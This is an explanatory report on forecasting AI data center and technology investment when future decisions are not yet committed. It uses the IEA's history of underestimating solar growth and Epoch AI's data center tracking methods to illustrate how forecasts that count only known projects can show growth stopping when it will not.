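# Forecasting technology investment when future decisions are not yet committed

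## What is decided, what is only announced, and what nobody has planned

Forecasts of technology investment estimate how much firms will spend on new buildings and equipment, and how much capacity that money will buy, usually some years ahead. Grid planners use them to decide how many power lines to build, investors to value suppliers, and researchers to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. These forecasts are all difficult because only some of the spending will go to projects already under construction. Some will go to projects that a sponsor has announced but may not build, and the rest to projects that nobody has planned yet. The unplanned share grows the further ahead the forecast extends.

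The main case today is the AI data center, a building full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest belong to or serve the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. A forecaster who counts only the projects these companies have committed to may show growth stopping when it will not, while counting every announcement may overstate growth. The size of each error and the way to correct it depend on what counts as a "known project".

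### Money, compute and capability

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the previous quarter. About two thirds went to processors and other equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly, and the rest went to longer-lived assets.

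A company's reported capex depends on its accounting as well as on how much it builds. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, but excludes operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. When the company lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, many of its future leases moved out of capex. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion as a result, although the company said its investment plans had not changed.

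Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, or the amount of calculation done with it. How much compute a firm gets for its capex depends on chip prices and efficiency. In the simplest form, the compute it adds in a year equals its spending on chips divided by the price per unit of compute. If spending rises by 20% while that price falls by 30%, the firm adds 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7, times as much compute as it did the year before. If spending rises by 20% only because chips cost 20% more, it adds the same amount as before. Microsoft said on the same call that higher component prices raised its capex, and that its own Maia 200 chip gives 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet.

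Electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), is often used as a proxy for compute because permits and grid filings disclose it, but it is an imperfect one because compute is growing faster. *AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, estimates that the record for power at a single site doubles every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every 7 months. At those rates, power would grow 12-fold over three years and compute 35-fold.

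A forecast of flat capex can still imply growing compute. Capex is a flow, measured per year, while installed compute is a stock that accumulates. If capex stayed level, installed compute would keep rising for as long as firms added more than they retired.

A forecaster could predict capex correctly and still be badly wrong about what AI systems will be able to do, because capability also depends on algorithms. Better software and model design get more useful work from the same chips. Microsoft said that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of the year by optimizing chips, systems and software together, and that a new image model had cut the cost of chip time in PowerPoint by up to 84%. These are Microsoft's figures for its own products, and they measure efficiency more than capability, but they show how much can change without a new building.

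### What binds the sponsor at each stage

A project starts as an idea, and most ideas leave no public trace. Hyperscalers buy or reserve land in several places at once and later quietly drop many of the sites, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). At this stage, the sponsor has committed only the money for the land.

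An announced project is one that its sponsor has made public, whether or not the sponsor is obliged to build it. The evidence may be a press release, a property filing or a non-binding letter of intent. For example, in June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt (MW) campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of the campus. Abandoning such a project causes its sponsor some embarrassment.

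The next stage is to secure a site, power and permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. How much a power request binds the sponsor depends on local rules, which vary widely. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that large customers asking to join the Texas grid had requested 438 GW as of June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. By August the queue had reached 474 GW, and the governor had paused new data center connections while the state audited the list, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

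A place in that queue is cheap. The state's regulator had proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost the sponsor of a 1 GW campus $50 million. The rule it adopted in September 2026 drops that fee and sets a flat $100,000 charge to begin a connection study, as Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) explains. A customer can also fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity. In Virginia, according to the Compute Law Blog, the developer of a 100 MW AI data center must sign a 14-year agreement, pay at least 85% of the monthly grid charge even if the building draws less power, post collateral, and give three years' notice before reducing its contracted demand. An application for power therefore indicates a much firmer project in Virginia than in Texas.

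Regulators have had to decide which planned projects to count in their own forecasts. To keep "phantom" load out of the official forecast of electricity demand, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) proposed counting a project only if it had a connection agreement, or a letter from a utility officer backed by evidence such as financial commitments and control of the site. A House version of the state's Senate Bill 6 (Texas Legislature) would also place an obligation on utilities, requiring any that accept a qualifying payment to preserve the customer's capacity.

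However, sponsors do not always want to look committed. Many public incentive programs pay only companies that have not yet committed to a location, and the National Law Review warned that a developer could lose its incentive by showing proof of site control too early. Some official paperwork may therefore lag behind what a sponsor has privately decided, even though press releases exaggerate.

The first large sums that a sponsor cannot easily recover come with financing and equipment orders. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and several big manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems commonly prepay 10–15% to hold their place. From about this point a project is committed, meaning that construction, binding contracts or equipment orders make it costly to abandon.

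Leases commit a company in the same way, often years before it pays anything. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, found that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet have promised about $1.09 trillion under leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centers. Microsoft's share is $329.1 billion, which BTW Media notes is neither current capex nor capacity that customers can already use. Murugaboopathy describes a substantial part of the spending as locked in. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) is more cautious about these leases and a further $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, noting that companies could in theory renegotiate and that the timing of the payments is unclear. Both are probably right, since how committed a company is depends on how much it would cost to leave, and even a firm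 contract may not settle which year the spending falls in.

Sponsors rarely abandon a project once construction starts. Federal Reserve staff found so few abandonments after this point that their model leaves them out (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*). Delays are more common. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver its first 50 MW in four months but needed ten or eleven, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was still fast for the industry. Completion is also not clearly defined, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers come online.

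### Lead time, and why the list thins out

Lead time is the time from the decision to invest until the asset works. Published figures for data centers vary widely, mainly because they count from different starting events. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In the Federal Reserve staff's data, projects worth more than $250 million took an average of 15 months from plan to construction and another 20 months to finish, nearly three years in total. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that going from buying land to delivery can take more than four years, and that a grid connection alone takes seven to ten years in some cities.

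Lead time determines how much of future investment a list of known projects can show. A large data center that will open next year is almost certainly under construction now, so next year's list is close to complete. A data center that will open in six years may not yet have a site, sponsor or name. The list therefore gets shorter for later years whether investment is rising, steady or falling, and the number of projects listed for a later year mostly reflects how far away that year is.

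Lead times also help identify projects that cannot open on schedule. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate counted up to 11 GW of capacity that sponsors had promised for that year but that showed no sign of construction, Axios reported. Buildings take 12 to 18 months to complete, so very little of that capacity could open in time. A more precise test uses Epoch AI's default assumption that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so one still without a roof in early August will probably not run before the new year.

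### Ten projects a year

A small example shows how the thinning list affects a forecast. A firm has long started ten equal projects every January, and will continue to do so. Each project takes two years, so the firm always has 20 under construction and finishes ten each year.

A forecaster visits early in year 1, just after the newest ten projects have started, and counts only the 20 projects under construction. Ten will finish at the end of year 1 and the other ten at the end of year 2. The forecast therefore shows 20 projects in progress in year 1, ten in year 2 and none from year 3 on, even though nothing about the firm has changed.

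A second forecaster also counts announced projects. Suppose the firm announces sites a year ahead and names two for every one it will build, to keep its options open. The second forecast then shows twenty projects starting in year 2, although only ten will.

| Projects under construction | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Counting only committed projects | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
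| Counting every announcement | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The second forecaster is 50% too high in year 2, exactly right in year 3, and as wrong as the first in year 4. Counting announcements only delays the forecast's collapse by a year. The year 3 forecast is right because the phantom projects happen to offset the projects that nobody has announced yet, and there is no reason to expect this in general.

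If each project costs $1 billion, spread evenly over its two years, actual spending is $10 billion a year. The first forecaster's spending figure falls to $5 billion in year 2, even though the forecast of how many projects finish that year is still correct. Spending forecasts go wrong sooner than forecasts of completed capacity because some of the money spent in year 2 goes to projects that start that year.

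Repeating the forecast a year later does not fix the problem. The forecaster raises year 2 from ten projects to 20 and year 3 from zero to ten, but now predicts a collapse in year 4. Each forecast vintage (a forecast identified by its publication date) predicts the same drop one year later than the last. This report uses "stasis bias" to mean a systematic tendency to forecast flat or falling investment once the known projects run out. Critics have long accused official solar power forecasts of something similar.

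Real lists contain both errors at once. Google's purchase commitments reached $707 billion in the most recent quarter that Axios covered in August 2026, up from $72.5 billion in 2025. A forecast based on the 2025 figure would have missed most of what Google signed for within months. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracked more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW each. It expects sponsors to build half of them and half of those to reach their planned power, so it estimates that 25% of the total announced capacity will be in use. That estimate looks too low because it leaves out campuses that open at, say, two thirds of their planned size, but a forecast that counted all the announced capacity would still be far too high.

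Such lists also change quickly. S&P Global, citing Lawrence Berkeley data, reported that in 2025 developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests to connect new US power plants to the grid and added 600 GW. A forecaster who started with an older list and removed every project that would later be withdrawn would still have missed the 600 GW of new requests.

### Forecasts and conditional scenarios

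The first forecaster's table row is true as a conditional scenario, which describes what would happen under a stated assumption. If nobody makes any new decisions, the firm will start nothing new and construction will end after year 2. The row is false as a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen.

Conditional scenarios of this kind can help a lender who wants to know what a company must pay even if it stops expanding, or a supplier who wants to know how long existing orders will keep a factory busy. But they are hard to check against events. If investment keeps growing, whoever wrote the scenario can always reply that the condition did not hold, which is fair only if readers knew about the condition and did not take the number for a prediction.

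Existing plans largely determine Brandsaas and colleagues' estimate of data center investment for about a year ahead. Beyond that, they publish several paths, each based on an assumption about the value of new projects that enter planning in a given period.

Corporate guidance is partly a forecast and partly a statement of intent, because the company giving it will also make many of the decisions. It also gets vaguer the further ahead it looks. In July 2026 Microsoft expected capex of more than $50 billion for the next quarter and about $175 billion for the calendar year. For the fiscal year running to June 2027, it said only that capex would grow.

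## Choosing what the baseline assumes: the record of solar power forecasts

A forecaster must first decide what to assume about future investment decisions. The baseline can have firms commit to no new projects, keep starting them at today's rate, or keep increasing that rate. This choice has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for ten years out.

Solar power offers the longest public record of how such a choice turns out. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which answers to the governments of mostly wealthy countries, publishes scenarios reaching decades ahead in its annual World Energy Outlook. In successive editions, the main scenario projected that annual additions of solar capacity would stay near their latest level or fall, while actual additions multiplied.

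### How the IEA builds its main scenario

For most of the 2010s the IEA called its main scenario New Policies, which it later renamed Stated Policies. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes New Policies as assuming that governments keep their present policies and renew any that would otherwise expire. A companion scenario, Current Policies, assumed that each policy ended on its expiry date. A Sustainable Development Scenario assumed more aggressive policies than either.

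The IEA now defines its two baselines slightly differently. According to Evans (2026), who covered the latest outlook for the climate website Carbon Brief, Stated Policies includes measures that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force, while Current Policies includes only those already legislated or in force. In his view, Current Policies therefore assumes that governments everywhere abandon their other plans.

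All these definitions concern only governments. The IEA uses a model to estimate how many solar panels developers and households will buy under a given set of policies, based on assumptions about costs, electricity demand and how much solar power the grid can absorb. A scenario that holds policy constant can therefore show solar additions rising, falling or staying flat.

### What the IEA projected and what happened

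Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the record famous with a chart that he updated for several years. By 2017 he had plotted the solar projections from 13 outlooks against actual installations. He concluded that in every edition since 2002 the IEA had assumed that solar "would hardly grow or even contract", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017). The chart shows installations as a steep curve, with a nearly level line branching off at each edition. Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* noted that the IEA raised the starting point every time to match the latest figures but did not carry the growth forward. Repeated forecasts for the firm that starts ten projects a year follow the same pattern, except that they fall to zero.

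The table below compares some of these projections with later counts. The 2010 figures come from Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026), a post on a chart-sharing site. The post gives total capacity, so the annual averages in the table are the change in that total divided by five years. The 2016 projection is from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), the 2018 projection is from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2025 projections are from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The IEA's count of actual additions in 2016 is from Modern Power Systems, and its count for 2025 is from pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The 2017 count is an industry estimate from DW's *Is the IEA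 underestimating renewables?* (2018).

| Projection | Projected solar additions per year | Actual additions per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 outlook, New Policies | 11 GW on average, 2016–2020 | 98 GW |
| 2010 outlook, New Policies | 17 GW on average, 2021–2025 | 335 GW |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW from 2016, later declining | 74 GW in 2016, 99 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 outlook, New Policies | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
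| 2025 outlook, Current Policies | About 540 GW on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 outlook, Stated Policies | About 650 GW | 605 GW in 2025 |

The IEA's 2010 projection had the world reaching 57 GW of solar capacity in 2015, but the agency counted 70 GW as early as 2011. By the end of 2025 the total was 2,383 GW, twelve times the 197 GW in the scenario. Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, is a weak source for this, but its figures imply a 2017 projection close to the one DW reports from the same outlook, about 85 GW. Actual capacity that year was 402 GW.

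The figures for actual installations are uncertain. For 2025, the International Renewable Energy Agency counts 510 GW of new solar and the IEA 605 GW. The trade body SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*, while IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from a research program linked to the IEA, gives about 690 GW. A gap of a third is small next to the errors in the older projections, but it matters for the newest ones, because 2025 installations fell short of the Stated Policies figure on the IEA's count and beat it on the two higher counts.

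Other renewables followed a similar course. The 2015 outlook projected that annual additions of all renewable power would stop growing at 144 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The world added 165 GW the next year and 800 GW in 2025, which was the 23rd record year in a row according to the IEA's *Technology* (2026).

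Official baselines can also be too high. The IEA's 2010 outlook projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, which DW puts at more than 110 GW too high. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The solar forecasts are famous partly because they were the baseline's worst failure.

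### Why the projections came out flat

Holding policy fixed is the explanation closest to the IEA's own account, and it has some merit. A subsidy program that supports a set amount of capacity each year will produce flat additions for as long as solar depends on it. The policy assumptions also clearly affected the IEA's forecasts. Koomey found that moving from the Current Policies scenario to New Policies nearly doubled annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 outlook and raised them by about half in the 2018 outlook. Moving from New Policies to Sustainable Development roughly doubled them again.

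Yet even scenarios with stronger policies fell far short of actual growth. The New Policies scenario projected solar additions of about 100 GW a year, and doubling them gives about 200 GW, a third of what the world installed in 2025. Even in the 2022 outlook's net-zero scenario, which works backward from a climate target, additions peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040, according to Lopez and colleagues. The world reached about that rate in 2025, 15 years earlier, with much weaker climate policies. Koomey also noticed that the logic was contradictory, because if policy had driven a decade of rapid growth, keeping the policy should have kept the growth going.

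Forecasting flat annual additions of solar capacity makes sense only if halving the price of panels would not lead people to buy more. Koomey points out that solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper each time cumulative production has doubled. If the world added a steady 100 GW a year for 20 years from the end of 2017, when it had 402 GW, capacity would reach about 2,400 GW, which is 2.6 doublings. The cost would then fall to between 0.75^2.6 and 0.8^2.6 of its starting level, or roughly half.

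The IEA also seems to have started from costs that were too high. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewables, complained in 2015 that solar was already as cheap as the IEA assumed it would be between 2025 and 2040. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reported that the IEA made a major update to its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar in its 2020 outlook, and that its projections rose significantly. This is good evidence that high cost assumptions had lowered the earlier projections. They don't explain everything, since the IEA still published a flat solar scenario five years after that update.

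Limits on growth may explain much of the rest. Koomey suspected, only as a possibility, that the IEA's model capped the share of electricity that could come from weather-dependent sources. He could not see why such a cap should limit growth from the first year of a scenario when nothing like it had slowed actual growth. Lopez and colleagues concluded that the model included only large grid batteries, leaving out home batteries and electric cars that can feed power back. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario has 3.9 terawatts (TW, or thousands of gigawatts) of batteries by 2050, against as much as 13.5 TW in LUT's own modeling. The LUT group advocates an entirely renewable energy system, and its projection of 63 TW of solar is as untested as the IEA's numbers once were. According to pv magazine, the IEA itself attributed the flat solar additions in the 2025 outlook's Current Policies scenario mainly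 to the difficulty of integrating more solar into the grid.

Many other forecasters expected a slowdown too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) describes this as the general assumption in academic and professional work, usually because solar output is intermittent and hard to store. Greenpeace, which supports solar, also projected too little of it, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. Hans-Josef Fell, the Energy Watch Group's president, told DW that the IEA's scenarios reflect its member governments' attachment to fossil fuels. Hoekstra, the best-known critic, doubted that political manipulation was the cause, and Greenpeace's similar error makes his view more likely than Fell's.

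It was right to expect some slowdown. The 2017 experience-curve paper, which forecast panel prices, assumed that cumulative solar production would keep growing by 32% a year until 2025. If capacity had grown at that rate from 222 GW in 2015, it would have reached about 3,570 GW by the end of 2025, about 50% more than the actual total. Simple extrapolation would still have been much closer than assuming constant additions of 50 GW a year, which would have given only 720 GW, less than a third of the actual total.

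Reliance on known projects explains the least about these long-range scenarios. A 2018 list of known solar farms could not have extended to 2035, and such lists never include household panels. If the IEA had counted only known projects, its projected additions would have fallen to zero within a few years. They fell to 90 GW instead, so the IEA was including many projects that nobody had planned yet, but it did not let their number grow. A forecaster can therefore include unannounced projects and still show stasis bias.

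### Adding "unplanned" capacity

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, explicitly allows for unannounced projects in its long-range projections. It separates "planned" additions, which are power plants that owners have reported to the agency, from "unplanned" ones. The agency's National Energy Modeling System adds unplanned plants when demand requires more capacity, choosing the types that cost least. These plants replace planned ones in the projections as the reported plans run out, so projected construction does not collapse just because the list has ended.

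Whether this is enough depends on the rule that generates the unplanned plants. For the firm that starts ten two-year projects every January, suppose a forecaster adds *u* unannounced projects a year from year 2. The forecast then has 20 projects under construction in year 1, 10 + *u* in year 2, and 2*u* in every later year. With *u* = 10, the forecast is correct. With *u* = 5, it falls to ten projects from year 3 onward, which looks much more sensible than a fall to zero but is half the true number. If the firm is growing, any constant *u* will eventually be too low.

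The EIA's treatment of wind power shows how such a rule can fail. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined the version of the model behind the agency's 1999 outlook. The model allowed for unplanned wind farms, but Koomey recalls that three levels of arbitrary limits kept wind from spreading even when high carbon taxes greatly improved its economics. A forecaster who adds a line for unannounced data centers faces the same problem and needs to decide what would make that line rise or fall.

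### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA has long replied that its critics misunderstand the outlook. Its spokesperson Jon Custer told DW in 2018 that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats that none of the scenarios is a forecast. On this view, if governments adopt stronger policies and solar grows faster than in the scenario, the scenario was not wrong.

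That defense is fair for policy but weaker for the rest of the gap. The IEA itself chose the cost assumptions and growth limits, which could be wrong even if no government changed its policies.

People also used the scenarios as forecasts, and the IEA gave them some reason to. In 2024 it described Stated Policies as "the prevailing direction of travel for the energy system", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, and most readers would take that to mean what the agency expects. Carbon Brief's article on solar underestimates reports that researchers often calibrate scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, to the IEA's. Climate researchers could therefore adopt a low solar number without the condition it depended on. Even specialist journalists present scenarios as forecasts, as the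 TaiyangNews headline about 540 GW shows.

The IEA's near-term reports are a cleaner test, because the agency does call those forecasts. In 2012 it forecast that solar capacity would grow from 70 GW in 2011 to 230 GW in 2017, according to pv magazine's *Global installed PV capacity to hit 230 GW; consolidation will continue* (2012). This was far more accurate than the 2010 outlook's figure for 2017, and it did project rising annual additions, from 21 GW in 2012 to 33 GW in 2017. But capacity actually reached 402 GW. Over the six years, the world added twice as much as the IEA had forecast, and in 2017 it added three times as much.

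The agency was still raising its forecasts in 2021. Evans reported that its May forecast of wind and solar additions for that year was more than 25% higher than the one it had published six months before, and nearly 40% higher than the one from a year before. It also exceeded the November "accelerated case", which was intended as optimistic. The increase was partly because the IEA had expected the pandemic to disrupt construction for longer than it did. In the United States, an expected extension of tax credits raised the forecast by more than 20%.

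The biggest change was in China, where known projects did matter. More developers were going ahead without subsidies than the IEA had expected. It raised its China forecast for 2021 and 2022 by 45%, explaining that the growing pipeline of unsubsidized projects had made it more optimistic. The earlier forecast had left those projects out largely because they were not yet on the list of known projects.

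### The 2025 and 2026 outlooks

The IEA's Current Policies Scenario, absent from the 2024 outlook, returned in 2025. Under it, solar additions stay flat at around their 2024 level, averaging 540 GW a year to 2035. By the IEA's count, the world added 605 GW in 2025, 12% more than the about 540 GW added in 2024, so additions exceeded the scenario's projected average in the year it was published.

The comparison with Stated Policies, at about 650 GW a year, does not quite isolate the effect of policy, because the two scenarios also differ in how quickly they assume new technologies can spread. Current Policies takes a generally cautious view of this, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025* explains.

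In its near-term forecast of October 2025, the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of new solar that year and just over 500 GW in 2026, with additions staying somewhat lower until 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). This time the agency had specific reasons for caution. It cut its US solar forecast by almost 40%, or about 140 GW by 2030, as federal policy turned against renewables. It also cut its forecast for renewables in China by 129 GW after the government changed how it auctions and integrates them, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. A slowdown attributed to a specific policy change is easier to defend and check than one that begins in the first year of every edition.

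The newest forecasts still put average annual additions close to the latest year's level. The 2025 forecast came to about 3.6 TW of new solar over 2025–2030, and the 2026 forecast is also 3.6 TW, for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Each covers six years and so averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world added in 2025. For renewables as a whole, Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* gives a projection of 4,770 GW over 2026–2031, or 795 GW a year, compared with 800 GW in 2025. Additions dip and then recover in that projection, but on average they show no growth from 2025.

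The 2026 World Energy Outlook, published in November, keeps both policy scenarios. Evans found that they had changed little from the year before, even though a crisis around the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Criticism has also continued, and that same month Hannam (2026) reported on a new book about the agency's habit of underestimating solar.

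Full-year counts for 2026 will not appear until 2027, so it is too early to say whether solar additions rose again. If they total about 500 GW, the IEA will have correctly forecast a fall, and Hoekstra's chart might have led readers to dismiss that forecast. If additions instead match the 605 GW of 2025, the October 2025 forecast will have been about 100 GW too low after one year.

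## Counting the data centers that are planned

A forecast of AI computing power over the next year or two depends mainly on which data centers are already under way. Research firms, banks and property brokers keep lists of them, but in 2026 their totals for US capacity due to open that year ranged from 12 to 24 GW. Much of the gap arises because they use different methods to decide whether a project exists, how big it is and when it will open.

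### How Epoch AI builds its database

Epoch AI publishes its procedure along with its results. According to its *Methodology*, researchers first look for sites in company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. They find some by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park. If they know only a site's county, they scan satellite images for freshly cleared land and compare the buildings there with data centers they have already identified.

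Sharper images then show whether a large building is a data center or a warehouse. The researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A series of images also shows when builders cleared the land, put on each roof and finished work.

Permits are the best public evidence about data centers that are not yet under construction. Most data centers need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the size of each generator. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Companies sometimes disclose power or chip numbers themselves.

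The next step is to estimate how much power the site can use. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system gives a good indication:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the servers, networking and storage can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied.

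Epoch AI finds that about 80% of its IT power estimates for data centers fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 500 MW could easily have 360 or 700 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

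They then estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. For many servers, that total is 1.74 times the chip's rated power. A site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with one-kilowatt chips, would hold about 57,000 of them. If each chip performed 2.5 times as well as Nvidia's H100, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents, the standard unit of AI computing capacity.

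When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. This guess greatly affects the compute estimate, because chips differ in how much compute they provide per megawatt. In Epoch AI's current data, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 MW, but New Carlisle has about 25% less compute.

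Finally, the researchers date each phase. The database has 576 dated entries for 96 sites, an average of six per site. In one entry for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI notes that two buildings looked complete but had fewer cars parked outside than the two already running, so they might still be starting up. Dates for unfinished buildings come from permit schedules and construction progress.

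### What the database leaves out

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites under 100 MW and some that do not appear in any news story or database. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure because they have no obvious outdoor fans.

Totals from different dates are hard to compare because coverage has grown quickly. When the database launched in November 2025, it held 13 sites with about 15% of world compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the increase since then comes from researchers adding sites that already existed. Similarly, Construction Dive reported that the data firm Cleanview's count of operating US data center projects rose by 124% between March and August 2026. The country can't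 have doubled its working data centers in five months, so most of that rise must reflect better records.

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. In practice, this limits most coverage to the next two or three years. The database is close to a list of committed projects, so growth levels off when the data is charted. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which plots the data, warns that the plateau after 2029 appears because the dataset ends and is not a forecast.

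### Checking five forecast dates

Opening dates can be wrong even for sites under construction. At the launch, Epoch AI forecast when five US campuses would reach 1 GW of total facility power, which is usually 20–50% above IT power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Reached 1 GW? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
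| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | Yes |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | Yes |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | No |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | At most 473 MW | No |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | Yes, at Abilene's usual overhead of 40% |

Three of the five had passed 1 GW by November, though the current figures don't show whether they did so on time. Microsoft's campus was eight months late and Meta's was six months late, unless Epoch AI has since changed how it measures them or now lists parts of Prometheus separately. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but the campus had 1.1 million in late November. All five campuses exist and are large, so a forecaster who used the list would have correctly predicted what companies were building, but would have expected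 some of it to be running sooner than it was.

### The dispute over 2026

People argued much more heatedly over how much of the capacity promised for 2026 would be built on time. Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 190 GW of data centers larger than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of these projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were scheduled for 2026. The firm found 5 GW under construction and expected 30–50% of the 2026 capacity to be late.

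Bloomberg (2026) then reported on April 1 that, by Sightline's count, as much as 12 GW of US data center capacity was due in 2026 and only a third of it was under construction. Tom's Hardware soon ran the story under the headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. "Canceled" was wrong for nearly all of that half, since Axios reported that Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations in February. Sightline also expected new capacity in 2026 to beat the previous year's record.

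In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a rebuttal. They gave Sightline's US figure as about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW. This seems to combine the US total with the worldwide construction figure, since a third of 12 GW is 4 GW. Their objections hold with either number.

One objection is that much of the 12 GW was never going to open in 2026. For example, the developer of Cloudburst, a planned 1.2 GW campus in Texas, intended to open only 50 MW that year, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW. Another company announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis expects such early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so their delays do not change its forecast for 2026.

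Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves. Sightline could plausibly have missed this because most developers do not publish the status of their projects. Olivia Wang, a Sightline analyst, told Latitude Media in *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* that the developer QTS is an exception. A count that relies on public statements may therefore list a project as showing "no sign of construction" only because its developer has not reported any.

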